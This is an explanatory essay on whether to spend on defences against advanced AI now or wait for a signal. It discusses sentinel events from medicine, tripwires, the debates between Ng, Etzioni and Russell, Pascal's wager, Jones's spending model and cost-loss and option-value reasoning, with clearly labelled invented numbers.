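# Using indicators and sentinel events to decide when to invest in defences against advanced AI

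## What is a sentinel event, and what is it meant to decide?

Governments, charitable funders and AI laboratories can pay for defences against advanced AI now, or keep the money until there is a sign that advanced AI is near. "Advanced AI" means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence. "Defences" are anything that reduces harm from these systems: alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend), computer security, biological protection, monitoring, law and institutions.

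A *sentinel event* is a single observable event that someone has chosen beforehand as a sign that something larger is near or has gone wrong. People who would rather wait to invest in defences against advanced AI sometimes name one, such as the widespread use of self-driving cars. They reason that machines that can't handle ordinary traffic are a long way from handling everything else, so the money has better uses for now.

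### Two different questions

Whether to invest in a defence now depends not only on how near advanced AI is, but also on what the defence costs and on its *build time*, the time from the decision to start until it works. Suppose everybody agreed that advanced AI was exactly 20 years off. A defence with a build time of 25 years would already be late, but we could safely wait another 19 years before starting one with a build time of a month.

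Waiting for a sign brings in another quantity, the *lead time*, which is the time between the signal and the danger it warns of. People also need time to notice the signal, believe it and release the money. So for any given defence, waiting works only if

lead time ≥ time to decide + build time.

Suppose a sentinel event gives ten years' warning, and people argue for two years before they start building a defence. A defence that takes five years to build would be ready three years early, but one that takes 15 years would be seven years late, even though the signal was perfectly accurate.

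Real signals won't be perfectly accurate. A *false alarm* is a signal without the danger, and it leads someone to spend money too early or for nothing. A *missed alarm* is the danger without a timely signal. How much an observation should change someone's estimate depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observation is if advanced AI is near than if it is far. An observation with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence, while one with a ratio of 3 would raise a one-in-ten chance that advanced AI is near to one in four. Despite the risk of error, waiting has *option value*, which is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. A funder who hasn't spent the money can still spend it on a better defence or on something else.

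Defences take such different amounts of time to build that no single signal is likely to suit them all. A laboratory that already has the controls and staff can withdraw a model from its customers within days, but a national system for reporting AI accidents takes longer. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, lists what the designers of such a system must decide, including which events count, what information to collect and how, who must report, by when, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. Passing the law and hiring staff could then easily take years. When the paper was written in 2025, Congress had not yet passed such a bill.

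Alignment research is among the slowest defences to prepare, because nobody can say when an unsolved problem will be solved. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, cites researchers' view that major advances in computer science have historically taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. This is a rough guide and weak evidence about any particular defence, because the researchers were arguing for steady research funding and the figure covers computer science in general. But if alignment research takes that long, a signal that gives ten years' warning would come too late.

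### A term from medicine

The phrase "sentinel event" grew out of an attempt to measure how well doctors and hospitals were doing. *Measuring the quality of medical care* (Rutstein, Berenberg and colleagues, 1976) proposed counting unnecessary illnesses, disabilities and deaths. It listed conditions where a single case would justify asking "Why did it happen?" and, separately, conditions where a critical rise in the rate would serve as an index of the quality of care. The same distinction is useful for AI. An *indicator* is a quantity that people follow over time, while a sentinel event either happens or doesn't. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, follows an indicator it calls the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need.

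Polio is the standard example of a disease for which a single case is a warning. Vaccination prevents it, so one patient means that immunisation has broken down somewhere. *Sentinel Health Events (Occupational)* (Rutstein, Mullan and colleagues, 1984) later extended the idea to diseases caused by work. It also gave the tests a condition had to pass for the original list: an ordinary physician could recognise it fairly easily, good care could have prevented or managed it, and one case was enough to justify a search for causes that somebody could fix.

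They traced the method to New York City in the 1930s, where investigators collected the facts of every maternal death and a group of obstetricians evaluated them. Maternal mortality then fell rapidly. Mullan and Murthy (1991), in *Occupational Sentinel Health Events*, went further and credited the reviews with the fall. The timing alone can't establish that the reviews caused it, but the story does show that doctors wanted a sentinel event to give them a reason to investigate.

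Even in medicine, sentinel events could fail as warnings. Rutstein and colleagues cited a test in which only six of 67 physicians diagnosed a straightforward case of asbestosis under the microscope. More than half of the 67 were board-certified pathologists, and all had chosen to take a week's course on lung disease. Rutstein and colleagues also conceded that by the time a doctor finds a case of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, the workplace where the exposure happened may have changed completely.

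American hospitals know the term "sentinel event" mostly from the Joint Commission, which accredits them and adopted a formal policy on such events in 1996. Its *Sentinel Event Policy and Procedures* defines a sentinel event as a safety event that reaches a patient and results in death, permanent harm, or severe temporary harm that requires intervention to sustain life, though some other events also count. These events are called "sentinel" because they signal a need for immediate investigation and response.

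Sentinel events for advanced AI lack much of what made the medical version work. Doctors could learn what a case of polio meant because they had seen many cases. A disease went on the occupational list only when the scientific literature documented the agent, industry and occupation behind it. For the 1991 update, Mullan and Murthy reviewed 314 articles, accepted 106 and put another 85 on hold until better studies could confirm them. Nobody can compile similar evidence linking self-driving cars to the arrival of advanced AI. A first arrival happens only once, so there are no earlier cases to show how often the sign came first, or by how many years.

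The medical event is also a harm in itself, and reviewers investigate it to find the cause. If they get it wrong, another case will probably turn up and they can try again. Someone who treats a car that drives itself safely as a sentinel event is using a success to predict a danger that may or may not follow, and may not get a second chance if the prediction is wrong.

Both versions appear in AI policy. The reporting system that Gailmard and colleagues want is close to the hospital model, since it would collect reports of harms and near misses from AI products already in use. A bad enough incident might become a *warning shot*, a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act. The forward-looking version is usually called a *canary*, after the birds that miners carried to detect bad air. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses the word for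 early warning signs of AI progress with large and hard-to-reverse effects on society. It proposes asking experts to identify the milestones on the way to such a change and map which depend on which, then treating the milestones that underpin many others as canaries. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist sceptical of AI risk, had used the image in 2020 for a list of milestones that included fully self-driving cars, according to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*.

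### The four parts of a tripwire

A *tripwire* links an event or indicator to a threshold and a response that people have agreed in advance. It therefore commits them to something, whereas watching for a canary does not. To judge a tripwire, a reader needs to know what somebody will observe, the threshold for responding, the lead time it should give, and the response.

The hospital rule has nearly all of them. Staff observe harm to patients, and the threshold is the list of outcomes in the definition. The trade-press article *JCAHO clarifies sentinel events compliance* describes the response under an early form of the policy, in which a hospital that the commission had put on "accreditation watch" had 30 days to submit a root cause analysis and a plan to correct the problem. Lead time matters little, since the harm has already happened and the aim is to protect the next patient. The weak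 point was observation. An interviewee in the same article estimated that each hospital had 10 to 20 sentinel events a year and thought that most went unreported.

Widespread self-driving cars do much worse on the same four points.

*What is observed.* "Self-driving" might mean a car that steers itself on a motorway while a person watches the road, a driverless taxi in one carefully mapped city, or a car that can go anywhere a human driver can. These achievements could come years apart.

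The threshold for "widespread" could be ten cities or most of the miles that people travel. In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council already counted self-driving cars among AI's significant breakthroughs because of their surprising success in races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in the 2000s. A loose enough threshold would therefore have been met long ago. A strict one might not be met until regulators approve the cars and owners replace their old ones, and those delays have little to do with how capable AI is.

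Someone who waits for self-driving cars before investing in defences must believe that the cars will arrive before advanced AI, with a lead time longer than the defences take to build. The difficulty of driving does not establish either point. A computer could in principle do most office and scientific work without ever controlling a vehicle, in which case the signal would come after the danger. The National Science and Technology Council classed self-driving vehicles as "Narrow AI", meaning systems for one specific application, and cautioned against inferring broad abilities from success at a single task.

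The response to a sentinel event should be agreed in advance, including who pays, how much, and for which defence. Otherwise, if the cars do fill the roads, the signal only starts an argument about what to do, which uses up lead time. It might not even start one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses *fire alarm* for a signal that makes it common knowledge that acting is socially acceptable, and not every striking event does that.

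A complete version might read as follows, with invented numbers. Once the transport department finds that cars with no human driver carried a tenth of passenger miles in American cities over a calendar year, a fund that Congress has already approved releases a stated sum for computer security and alignment research. The plan assumes that advanced AI will still be at least ten years away at that point. Critics could dispute any part of this plan, especially the ten-year assumption. But the vaguer "wait for self-driving cars" also depends on an assumption about lead time, which it leaves unstated.

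### Monitoring and the power cord in 2016

The White House report of October 2016 contains an early official version of the idea. At its workshops, officials had asked researchers how a government could recognise that general AI might be approaching, and the National Science and Technology Council sorted the answers into three types. Some researchers would watch for a single system that succeeded at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others would look for one method that could do what had previously taken several. Others named specific technical problems, most often transfer learning, which means applying what a system learned in one task to another. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might learn to translate Chinese into French much faster.

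The housecleaning robot milestone has a rough threshold, since the standard is human performance, but none of the milestones has a lead time. The recommended response was for a government subcommittee to monitor milestones and report regularly to senior officials, for the government to watch progress in other countries, and for industry to keep the government informed, including about milestones likely to be reached soon. None of this would automatically lead to spending or new rules. The drafters also recognised that monitoring could get harder, because it relied on companies publishing their results and competition might make them more secretive.

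They stopped there because, in their assessment, concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", since the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. They thought the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks and invest in some research on longer-term ones. If that is correct, nobody needs a tripwire yet. But the argument holds only while the same defences work against present and future risks, so it doesn't cover a defence that is slow to build and useful only against advanced AI. The report's covering letter called broadly human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years. Advances in computer science had needed 15 years or more, so a defence that has to start in the laboratory would have at most five years of slack, which is less than the report's tone suggests.

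The letter is dated 12 October 2016. On the same day, WIRED published online a conversation between President Barack Obama, its guest editor, and Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, according to MIT News' *President Obama discusses artificial intelligence Media Lab Joi Ito*. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, reprinted the part about AI risk. Ito said a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years. He thought it would first take "a dozen or two different breakthroughs", and that people could monitor when those were likely to happen. Obama answered that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord", ready to yank it out of the wall when they saw it was about to happen.

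It was a joke, but it supplies the response that Ito's remark lacked, and that response would take almost no time to build. If pulling a plug were enough, a few minutes' warning would be sufficient. But the plan depends on there being only one plug, and on the person beside it knowing what to look for. Ito didn't name the breakthroughs or say how many would have to happen before anyone should worry, and a count alone can mislead. Suppose 20 are necessary. If they come at an even pace over 40 years, the tenth leaves 20 years to prepare. If the last ten come in a rush, it might leave two.

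In the same conversation, Obama said his serious advice to his national security team had been to worry less for now about machines taking over the world and more about hostile groups using AI to break into critical systems, which he saw as an extension of existing cybersecurity work. Computer security also defends against advanced AI, so even this version of waiting meant paying for one defence straight away.

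## Why spend on a danger that may be distant?

The best-known critics of early spending on defences against advanced AI think the danger is too distant or too improbable to come before problems that AI is already causing. Their case doesn't rest on the claim that advanced AI could never be dangerous. The dispute is therefore mostly about priorities, and it depends on what a given sum of money would achieve if spent on each.

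### The case for dealing with other problems first

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Crowding and pollution might be killing people there hundreds of years from now, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Oren Etzioni was still quoting the comparison five years later.

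Ng claimed that evil AI may be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and that he could see no way to do useful work on it yet. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, a Quora answer that HuffPost republished, he also wrote that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". He thought lost jobs were a more important problem.

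In his 2020 article on canaries, Etzioni also argued that Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), was making the same mistake as Blaise Pascal by planning for very improbable catastrophes as though they were inevitable. Pascal, the 17th-century philosopher, had argued that people should act as if the Christian God exists, since even a small chance of everlasting hell outweighs any ordinary sacrifice. Such an argument can justify almost anything. Etzioni imagined an anti-Christian God who sends people to hell for every Christian act, which would make Pascal's advice disastrous, and he saw no logical reason to prefer one wager to the other. The full text of his article appears in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong.

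He also said that talk of AI catastrophe without canaries to back it up distracts from regulating AI's effect on employment and from preventing discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. *Nature* similarly told people in a 2023 editorial to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

Early action can also do damage if it means restricting AI. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that holding back research would mean losing benefits such as those from AI programs that help detect cancer and reduce the risk of aeroplane collisions. It recommends watching for signs of trouble and leaving the more speculative dangers to conferences and workshops for now. The potential loss of benefits is a good reason to be careful about slowing AI down, but a much weaker reason not to fund alignment research or better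 computer security, which don't require giving up such programs.

### Aliens and asteroids

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, has replied to Ng with several comparisons. In one from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, according to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, an alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. An earlier version appeared in a 2014 newspaper article by Hawking, Russell and colleagues. The reply is absurd because people who expected a landing in 30 years would not wait until the last year to prepare.

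In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell's second comparison is to an asteroid. He asks whether people who knew a large asteroid would hit Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He expects they would begin an emergency project at once, because nobody could know in advance how long the solution would take.

Both stories assume that the danger is certain and will arrive on a known date, which makes them easier to judge than the real case. But uncertainty doesn't make Ng's conclusion right. If astronomers thought the alien message had a one-in-ten chance of being genuine, most people would still want somebody to work on it, though they might accept a smaller budget.

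Ng's claim about useful work is harder to answer. He thought that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms from those of 2015, in which case early safety research might have been about the wrong machines. Similarly, a committee preparing for unknown aliens, without anything like the calculated path of an asteroid to guide it, might spend 30 years on the wrong defences. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni* gave a reason to start early anyway. Somebody has to work out which routes to advanced AI are most likely to be safe, and the answer is useful only if it comes well before anyone takes one.

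Russell also thinks the Mars comparison is misleading because nobody is trying to move billions of people there. Companies and governments are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He suggests a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

### How much does distance matter?

Charitable funders, especially those in the effective altruism movement, often rank problems by *importance*, *tractability* and *neglectedness*. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is how large a percentage increase an extra dollar buys. Multiplying the three gives the good that an extra dollar does.

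If a distant danger has a 2% chance of killing ten million people, its expected toll (the probability times the loss) is 200,000 deaths. A present harm that will certainly kill 200,000 people unless somebody does more about it has the same expected toll.

| | Present harm | Distant danger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of the problem that 1% more money solves | 0.1% | 0.02% |
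| Current spending | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Deaths that an extra $1 million prevents | 20 | 200 |

Progress on the distant danger is five times harder, but an extra million dollars still does ten times as much good there because it adds 5% to a tiny budget, compared with only 0.1% to the large budget for the nearer danger.

The calculation so far ignores how distant the danger is. The usual way to account for this is to discount future benefits by some percentage for each year of delay, although many philosophers object to doing this with lives. At 3% a year, a wait of 30 years reduces the 200 lives to about 82, which is still four times the figure for the present harm. A wait of 300 years reduces them to 0.03. Even at 1% a year, the figures are about 148 for 30 years and 10 for 300 years.

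If Ng was right that the danger is hundreds of years away, his conclusion follows fairly easily for anyone who discounts at these rates. But if it's 30 years away, distance alone does little to settle whether to spend now. People tend to call both dates "distant", and I suspect this makes distance sound like a stronger argument than it is.

The table makes spending on the distant danger look better than it may be, because a danger that few people work on today may attract much more money later. If later funders spend $10 billion on it before it arrives, $1 million spent today is only 0.01% of the eventual total and, by the same arithmetic, prevents 0.4 deaths. To justify spending it now, someone has to show that early work achieves something later money can't buy, such as a head start on a defence that takes a long time to build.

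A field may also be neglected because nobody knows what to do in it. If 1% more money would solve less than 0.002% of the distant problem, spending on the present harm is the better choice even before any discounting.

### The argument over Etzioni's survey

Etzioni had already argued about dates in 2016, using a survey of AI researchers. He wanted to challenge Bostrom, who had cited surveys of his own. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent one question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with long records of important work. It asked when "we" would achieve superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty fellows answered:

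- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and still thought AI was a threat. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked about threats. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about them, and more than half of those who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad on balance or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also thought that the dates from the two surveys agreed, and that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been that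 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable.

I think Dafoe and Russell clearly won this exchange. A person can expect something in 40 years and worry about it now, as many people do about climate change. Etzioni's top category also grouped someone who expected superintelligence in 26 years with someone who expected it in 300. That difference matters most for deciding whether to spend.

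*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) summarised expert opinion as giving about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad". This doesn't prove very much, because "bad" could cover outcomes far milder than extinction, and expertise in building AI doesn't make someone an expert forecaster of its effects. Dafoe and Russell said that Bostrom's case had never depended on superintelligence being imminent.

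Etzioni's published response didn't address the point about the 25 years. He said that claims about AI risk should rest on data, which he had tried to supply, and that the two sides still differed on many details. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The distraction claim could be about people's attention or about money. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the attention version in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. (An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of something comparably bad and permanent.) They ran three online experiments with, by Hoes's count, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to see how different portrayals of AI's dangers affected what people worried about.

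Participants who saw the existential warnings became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* reproduces a post in which Hoes says that people consistently put current threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of extinction. She calls the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" in the post, so she doesn't seem to have wanted to vindicate people who worry about them.

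This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry and that extinction uses it up, but it is much weaker evidence about budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A regulator with ten investigators who assigns two of them to catastrophic risks has eight left for credit scoring, however worried people are about both. Ng's complaint was about this kind of misallocation, and testing it would require records of where money and staff came from when institutions took up existential risk.

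Huw Price, a philosopher and former director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts that time and money are limited. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), his reply to the *Nature* editorial, he argues that this is a reason to plan for present and future risks together, since the same regulators and laws will have to deal with both. But a defence that is useful only against advanced AI still competes with present needs for money, and the best anyone can do is compare what the money would achieve in each use.

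### When does a small probability become Pascal's wager?

*Response to Oren Etzioni* answers the objection that preparing for advanced AI is a form of Pascal's wager by comparing it with preparing for ordinary risks. The chance that human-level AI will arrive soon may be small, but it's much higher than the chance of a car accident today or of a house burning down, and people wear seat belts and buy insurance without believing in the wager.

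Suppose a $400,000 house has a one-in-2,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $200, but a family might sensibly pay $300 for insurance because a fire would ruin them. The same reasoning applies to advanced AI. Suppose it has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and a research programme would lower that to 0.99%. The programme would save 800,000 lives in expectation, and still 80,000 if the estimate of its effect were ten times too high.

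A Pascal-type version of the argument would start from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that a programme will prevent a catastrophe. Because the future could contain 10³⁰ people, the programme would save a quadrillion lives in expectation, about 125,000 times the number of people now alive. This reasoning would justify giving the programme everything we have.

Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one-in-a-quadrillion chance from one a thousand times smaller, and anyone who dislikes the answer can change it by assuming a far larger future population. Etzioni's rival god is also a serious problem here, because the programme might have a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of causing the catastrophe, perhaps by giving someone a dangerous idea. That would cancel out an equal chance of preventing it, and if causing it were even slightly more likely, the programme's expected harm would be enormous.

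Rival possibilities also exist at ordinary probabilities, but they don't automatically cancel out. For example, safety research might backfire by helping companies build advanced AI sooner. If the research lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points but this side effect raises it by 0.002 points, it still saves 640,000 lives in expectation. People can look for evidence about both effects and revise their estimates.

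A small chance of making a difference isn't enough to make something a Pascal's wager. If the research programme costs $1 billion and each dollar does the same amount of good, a $1,000 donation has a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Fastening a seat belt on one short trip is also very unlikely to save a life, but we do it because we know roughly what seat belts achieve over many trips.

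The insurance comparison is weak in one respect, because insurers have records of millions of houses and cars, while estimates of the risk from AI rest mostly on opinion. In a survey of more than 2,500 researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A sceptic can reasonably distrust those figures, but dismissing the argument as a Pascal's wager requires confidence that the true figure is minuscule, and that confidence also needs evidence.

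Price mainly argues that this evidence has to be stronger when the potential damage is greater. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could destroy the species. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-ten-million risk amounts to 800 expected deaths, which seems enough to justify some effort. But Price's rule only identifies which risks to take seriously, not how much to spend on each, and many speculative disasters could exceed such a low threshold.

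One way to keep an argument honest is to leave future generations out of it and see if it still works.

### How much would be worth spending?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates what avoiding a risk of death is worth. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide which safety measures are worth paying for. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. As a benchmark, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

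What people would pay to remove a risk is different from what they should spend when money removes only some of it. In Jones's model, a person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The best division satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where *s* is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts η at 0.01, δ at 1% and *V* at 180, since $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The product is 0.018, so spending would be about 1.8% of GDP.

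Jones deliberately uses low figures. In the full model, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Halving the initial risk to 0.5% lowers this to 8.3%.

Jones then varied his assumptions. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the time until the danger from five to 20 years. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. On average, the model justified spending more than 8% of GDP. In most cases it justified at least 1%, or about $850 a year for each American.

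Some combinations justify spending nothing, mainly those with a low risk and ineffective spending. Solving Jones's equation with his other baseline assumptions shows that the best amount falls to zero when the risk is below about a quarter of 1%, or when the risk is 1% and a whole year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable part of the risk. The argument is therefore unlike Pascal's wager, because a small enough risk justifies no spending. The exact cut-offs depend on the shape of the curve Jones chose for the effect of spending. If the first few million dollars in a neglected field are unusually effective, a modest budget could make sense even below these cut-offs.

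The model's value of life comes from established practice, and its estimate of the risk is at least based on surveys, but its figure for the effectiveness of spending is close to a guess. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of alignment research removes. Someone who agrees with Ng that useful work isn't possible yet would set that figure near zero, and the model would then justify no spending. I find the estimate more persuasive as a reply to Etzioni than as a budget. It shows that a 1% risk can justify large sums without assuming infinite stakes or counting trillions of future people, as long as the money does some good.

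Jones also models a danger that arrives within 20 years, which is not very distant. The person in his model chooses a level of spending once, before learning anything more, so we can't use the model to judge whether some of the money would do more good if spent after a signal.

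## When is it better to wait for a signal?

It is often sensible to wait for a signal. A town council waits for a forecast of ice before salting its roads, because if it salted them every night of the year, most of the salt would be wasted. Meteorologists have a simple rule for how likely ice must be to justify salting, and the rule also applies, within limits, to defences against advanced AI.

### The cost-loss rule

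Suppose a council pays £10,000 to salt the roads for one night, and ice on unsalted roads causes £100,000 worth of accidents that salt would have prevented. If the council salts, it pays £10,000 whatever happens. Otherwise it loses £100,000 if ice forms and nothing if it doesn't, so its expected loss is £100,000 times the probability of ice. Salting is therefore cheaper on average whenever that probability is above 10%. In general, it pays to act when

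p > C / L,

where *p* is the probability of the bad event, *C* is the cost of acting and *L* is the loss that acting prevents. *Predictability and economic value*, which gives ice on the road as an example, traces this *cost-loss model* back to Ångström in 1922.

An accurate forecast makes no difference if it doesn't change the decision. If the chance of ice on the roads rises from 1% to 5%, a council should still not salt them. The same applies to signs of advanced AI. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% probability. A defence that costs 4% of the loss it prevents is worth buying without a signal. If the defence costs 30% of the loss, it is better to wait for a signal that is at least 3.9 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

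The council makes its decision many times, so good and bad luck tend to even out. Stephenson (2025) studies this repeated case and derives the expected total loss and its variance. A catastrophe from advanced AI might happen only once, in which case bad luck would have no chance to even out. Anyone who dislikes large gambles may therefore want to act at a lower probability than C/L, for the same reason that people insure their houses.

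The council also has to decide tonight, whereas a charitable funder can often wait until next year, when it may know more. The basic rule leaves out the value of being able to wait.

### Option value cuts both ways

Economists first worked out the value of delay for environmental decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop land when nobody yet knows its value as wilderness. Because development is irreversible and people can still develop preserved land later, preservation has extra value whenever they expect to learn more. The OECD calls this *quasi-option value* and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If nobody will know any more in ten years, a ten-year delay has no quasi-option value.

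With AI, the spending might be the irreversible commitment. If a funder pays for ten years of research on a kind of machine that nobody ends up building, it can't recover the money or the researchers' time. But a missed chance to prepare may be just as irreversible. A funder that saves its money for ten years can't then buy ten years of research experience overnight.

Robert Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) shows how these two effects compete. In his example, a policy costing $2 billion would permanently stop emissions of a pollutant that builds up in the environment. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, the annual damage per ton will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability.

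Adopting the policy at once passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, because it prevents $2.5 billion of damage and costs $2 billion. But society does better by waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the damage turns out to be high. Half the time it never has to spend the $2 billion, and this saving outweighs the damage from the extra pollution by $87 million.

Pindyck then lowers the share of the pollutant that disappears naturally each year from 2% to 1%. The damage now lasts longer, and acting at once is worth $162 million more than waiting. Before citing "option value" as a reason to wait, decision-makers therefore need to compare how hard it would be to undo acting too early and acting too late. Charles Sims, an economist who has modelled environmental tipping points, notes that the irreversibility of policy costs often has the larger effect, which favours waiting.

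Greater uncertainty also favours waiting in Pindyck's example. If the later damage will be either $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. The average damage is the same, but early spending would be a bigger mistake if the damage fell to zero, and society could still adopt the policy in year ten if it rose to $40.

The comparison with AI gets difficult at this last step. Pindyck's policy still works in year ten, even though the pollution from the first ten years remains, but a defence against advanced AI might be useless if it's finished a year late. Pindyck's decision-maker also knows exactly when the news will arrive, whereas nobody waiting for self-driving cars as a signal knows when they will come.

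### A worked comparison

This example uses invented numbers to combine the two sides. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% probability and would cost 1,000 units without a defence, and that a defence would halve the damage. One policy is to keep a programme running for the 20 years before any signal, which costs 20 units and ensures that the defence is ready in time. The other is to spend nothing until the signal and then build the defence, which takes five years. The lead time is equally likely to be any whole number of years from one to ten. For simplicity, the example leaves out spending after the signal.

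Waiting fails if the lead time is one, two, three or four years, which is four cases out of ten. Its expected cost is therefore

0.1 × 0.4 × 500 = 20 units,

exactly what the early programme costs. With a build time of eight years, waiting fails in seven cases out of ten and costs 35 units, so starting early is better.

| Policy | Spending before the signal | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
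| Never build the defence | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Start now | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Wait, with a five-year build | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Wait, with an eight-year build | 0 | 85 | 85 |

The cost-loss rule gives the same answer if we use the right probability. The programme costs 20 units and the defence prevents a loss of 500, so C/L is 4%. With a five-year build, starting now helps only if the catastrophe is coming *and* the signal would leave too little time. The probability of both is 10% × 40%, or 4%, which equals C/L. Using the 10% probability of catastrophe alone would overstate the case for starting now.

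Two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about waiting, because one trusts the signal more. But someone who thinks the probability of a catastrophe is only 1% shouldn't pay 20 units for the early programme, even if the signal is useless.

The example favours waiting by assuming that people start building on the day of the signal and that a signal always comes. If they argue for two years first, a five-year defence needs seven years of warning, and the expected cost of waiting rises from 20 units to 30. If they start at once but there's a one-in-five chance that the signal never comes, the cost rises to 26. The range of one to ten years is made up too, and evidence about real lead times could change the answer a lot in either direction.

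False alarms are another reason not to wait. People who build a defence whenever the signal goes off will sometimes build one they don't need, and after a few false alarms they might ignore a real one. They could demand a stricter signal, but it would probably come later and leave less time to build. However, the early programme also wastes its 20 units in the nine cases out of ten where the catastrophe never comes.

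The programme might also prepare the wrong defence. If so, its managers have no head start when the signal comes and have to begin again. With an eight-year build, a head start on the right defence is worth 35 units and costs 20, so the programme is worthwhile only if it has at least a 57% chance of preparing the right one. With a five-year build, it would have to be certain. The risk of preparing the wrong defence is the strongest reason to put off work on a distant danger, and it applies much more to some kinds of work than to others.

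### Which work can wait?

Work done early may turn out to be misdirected or unnecessary, a problem the philosopher Toby Ord calls *nearsightedness*. In *The timing of labour aimed at existential risk*, Ord (2014) imagined someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might later discover that AI wasn't the biggest risk, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that such specific research would have less than a tenth of the expected value if done in 2014 rather than later.

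He thought other work was more valuable early. If a whole field is heading in the wrong direction, it's better to find out soon. Training is useful for more years if it comes at the start of a career. An hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later. Money, political influence and trained people are also useful against whatever the danger turns out to be, so it matters less if people can't foresee it clearly.

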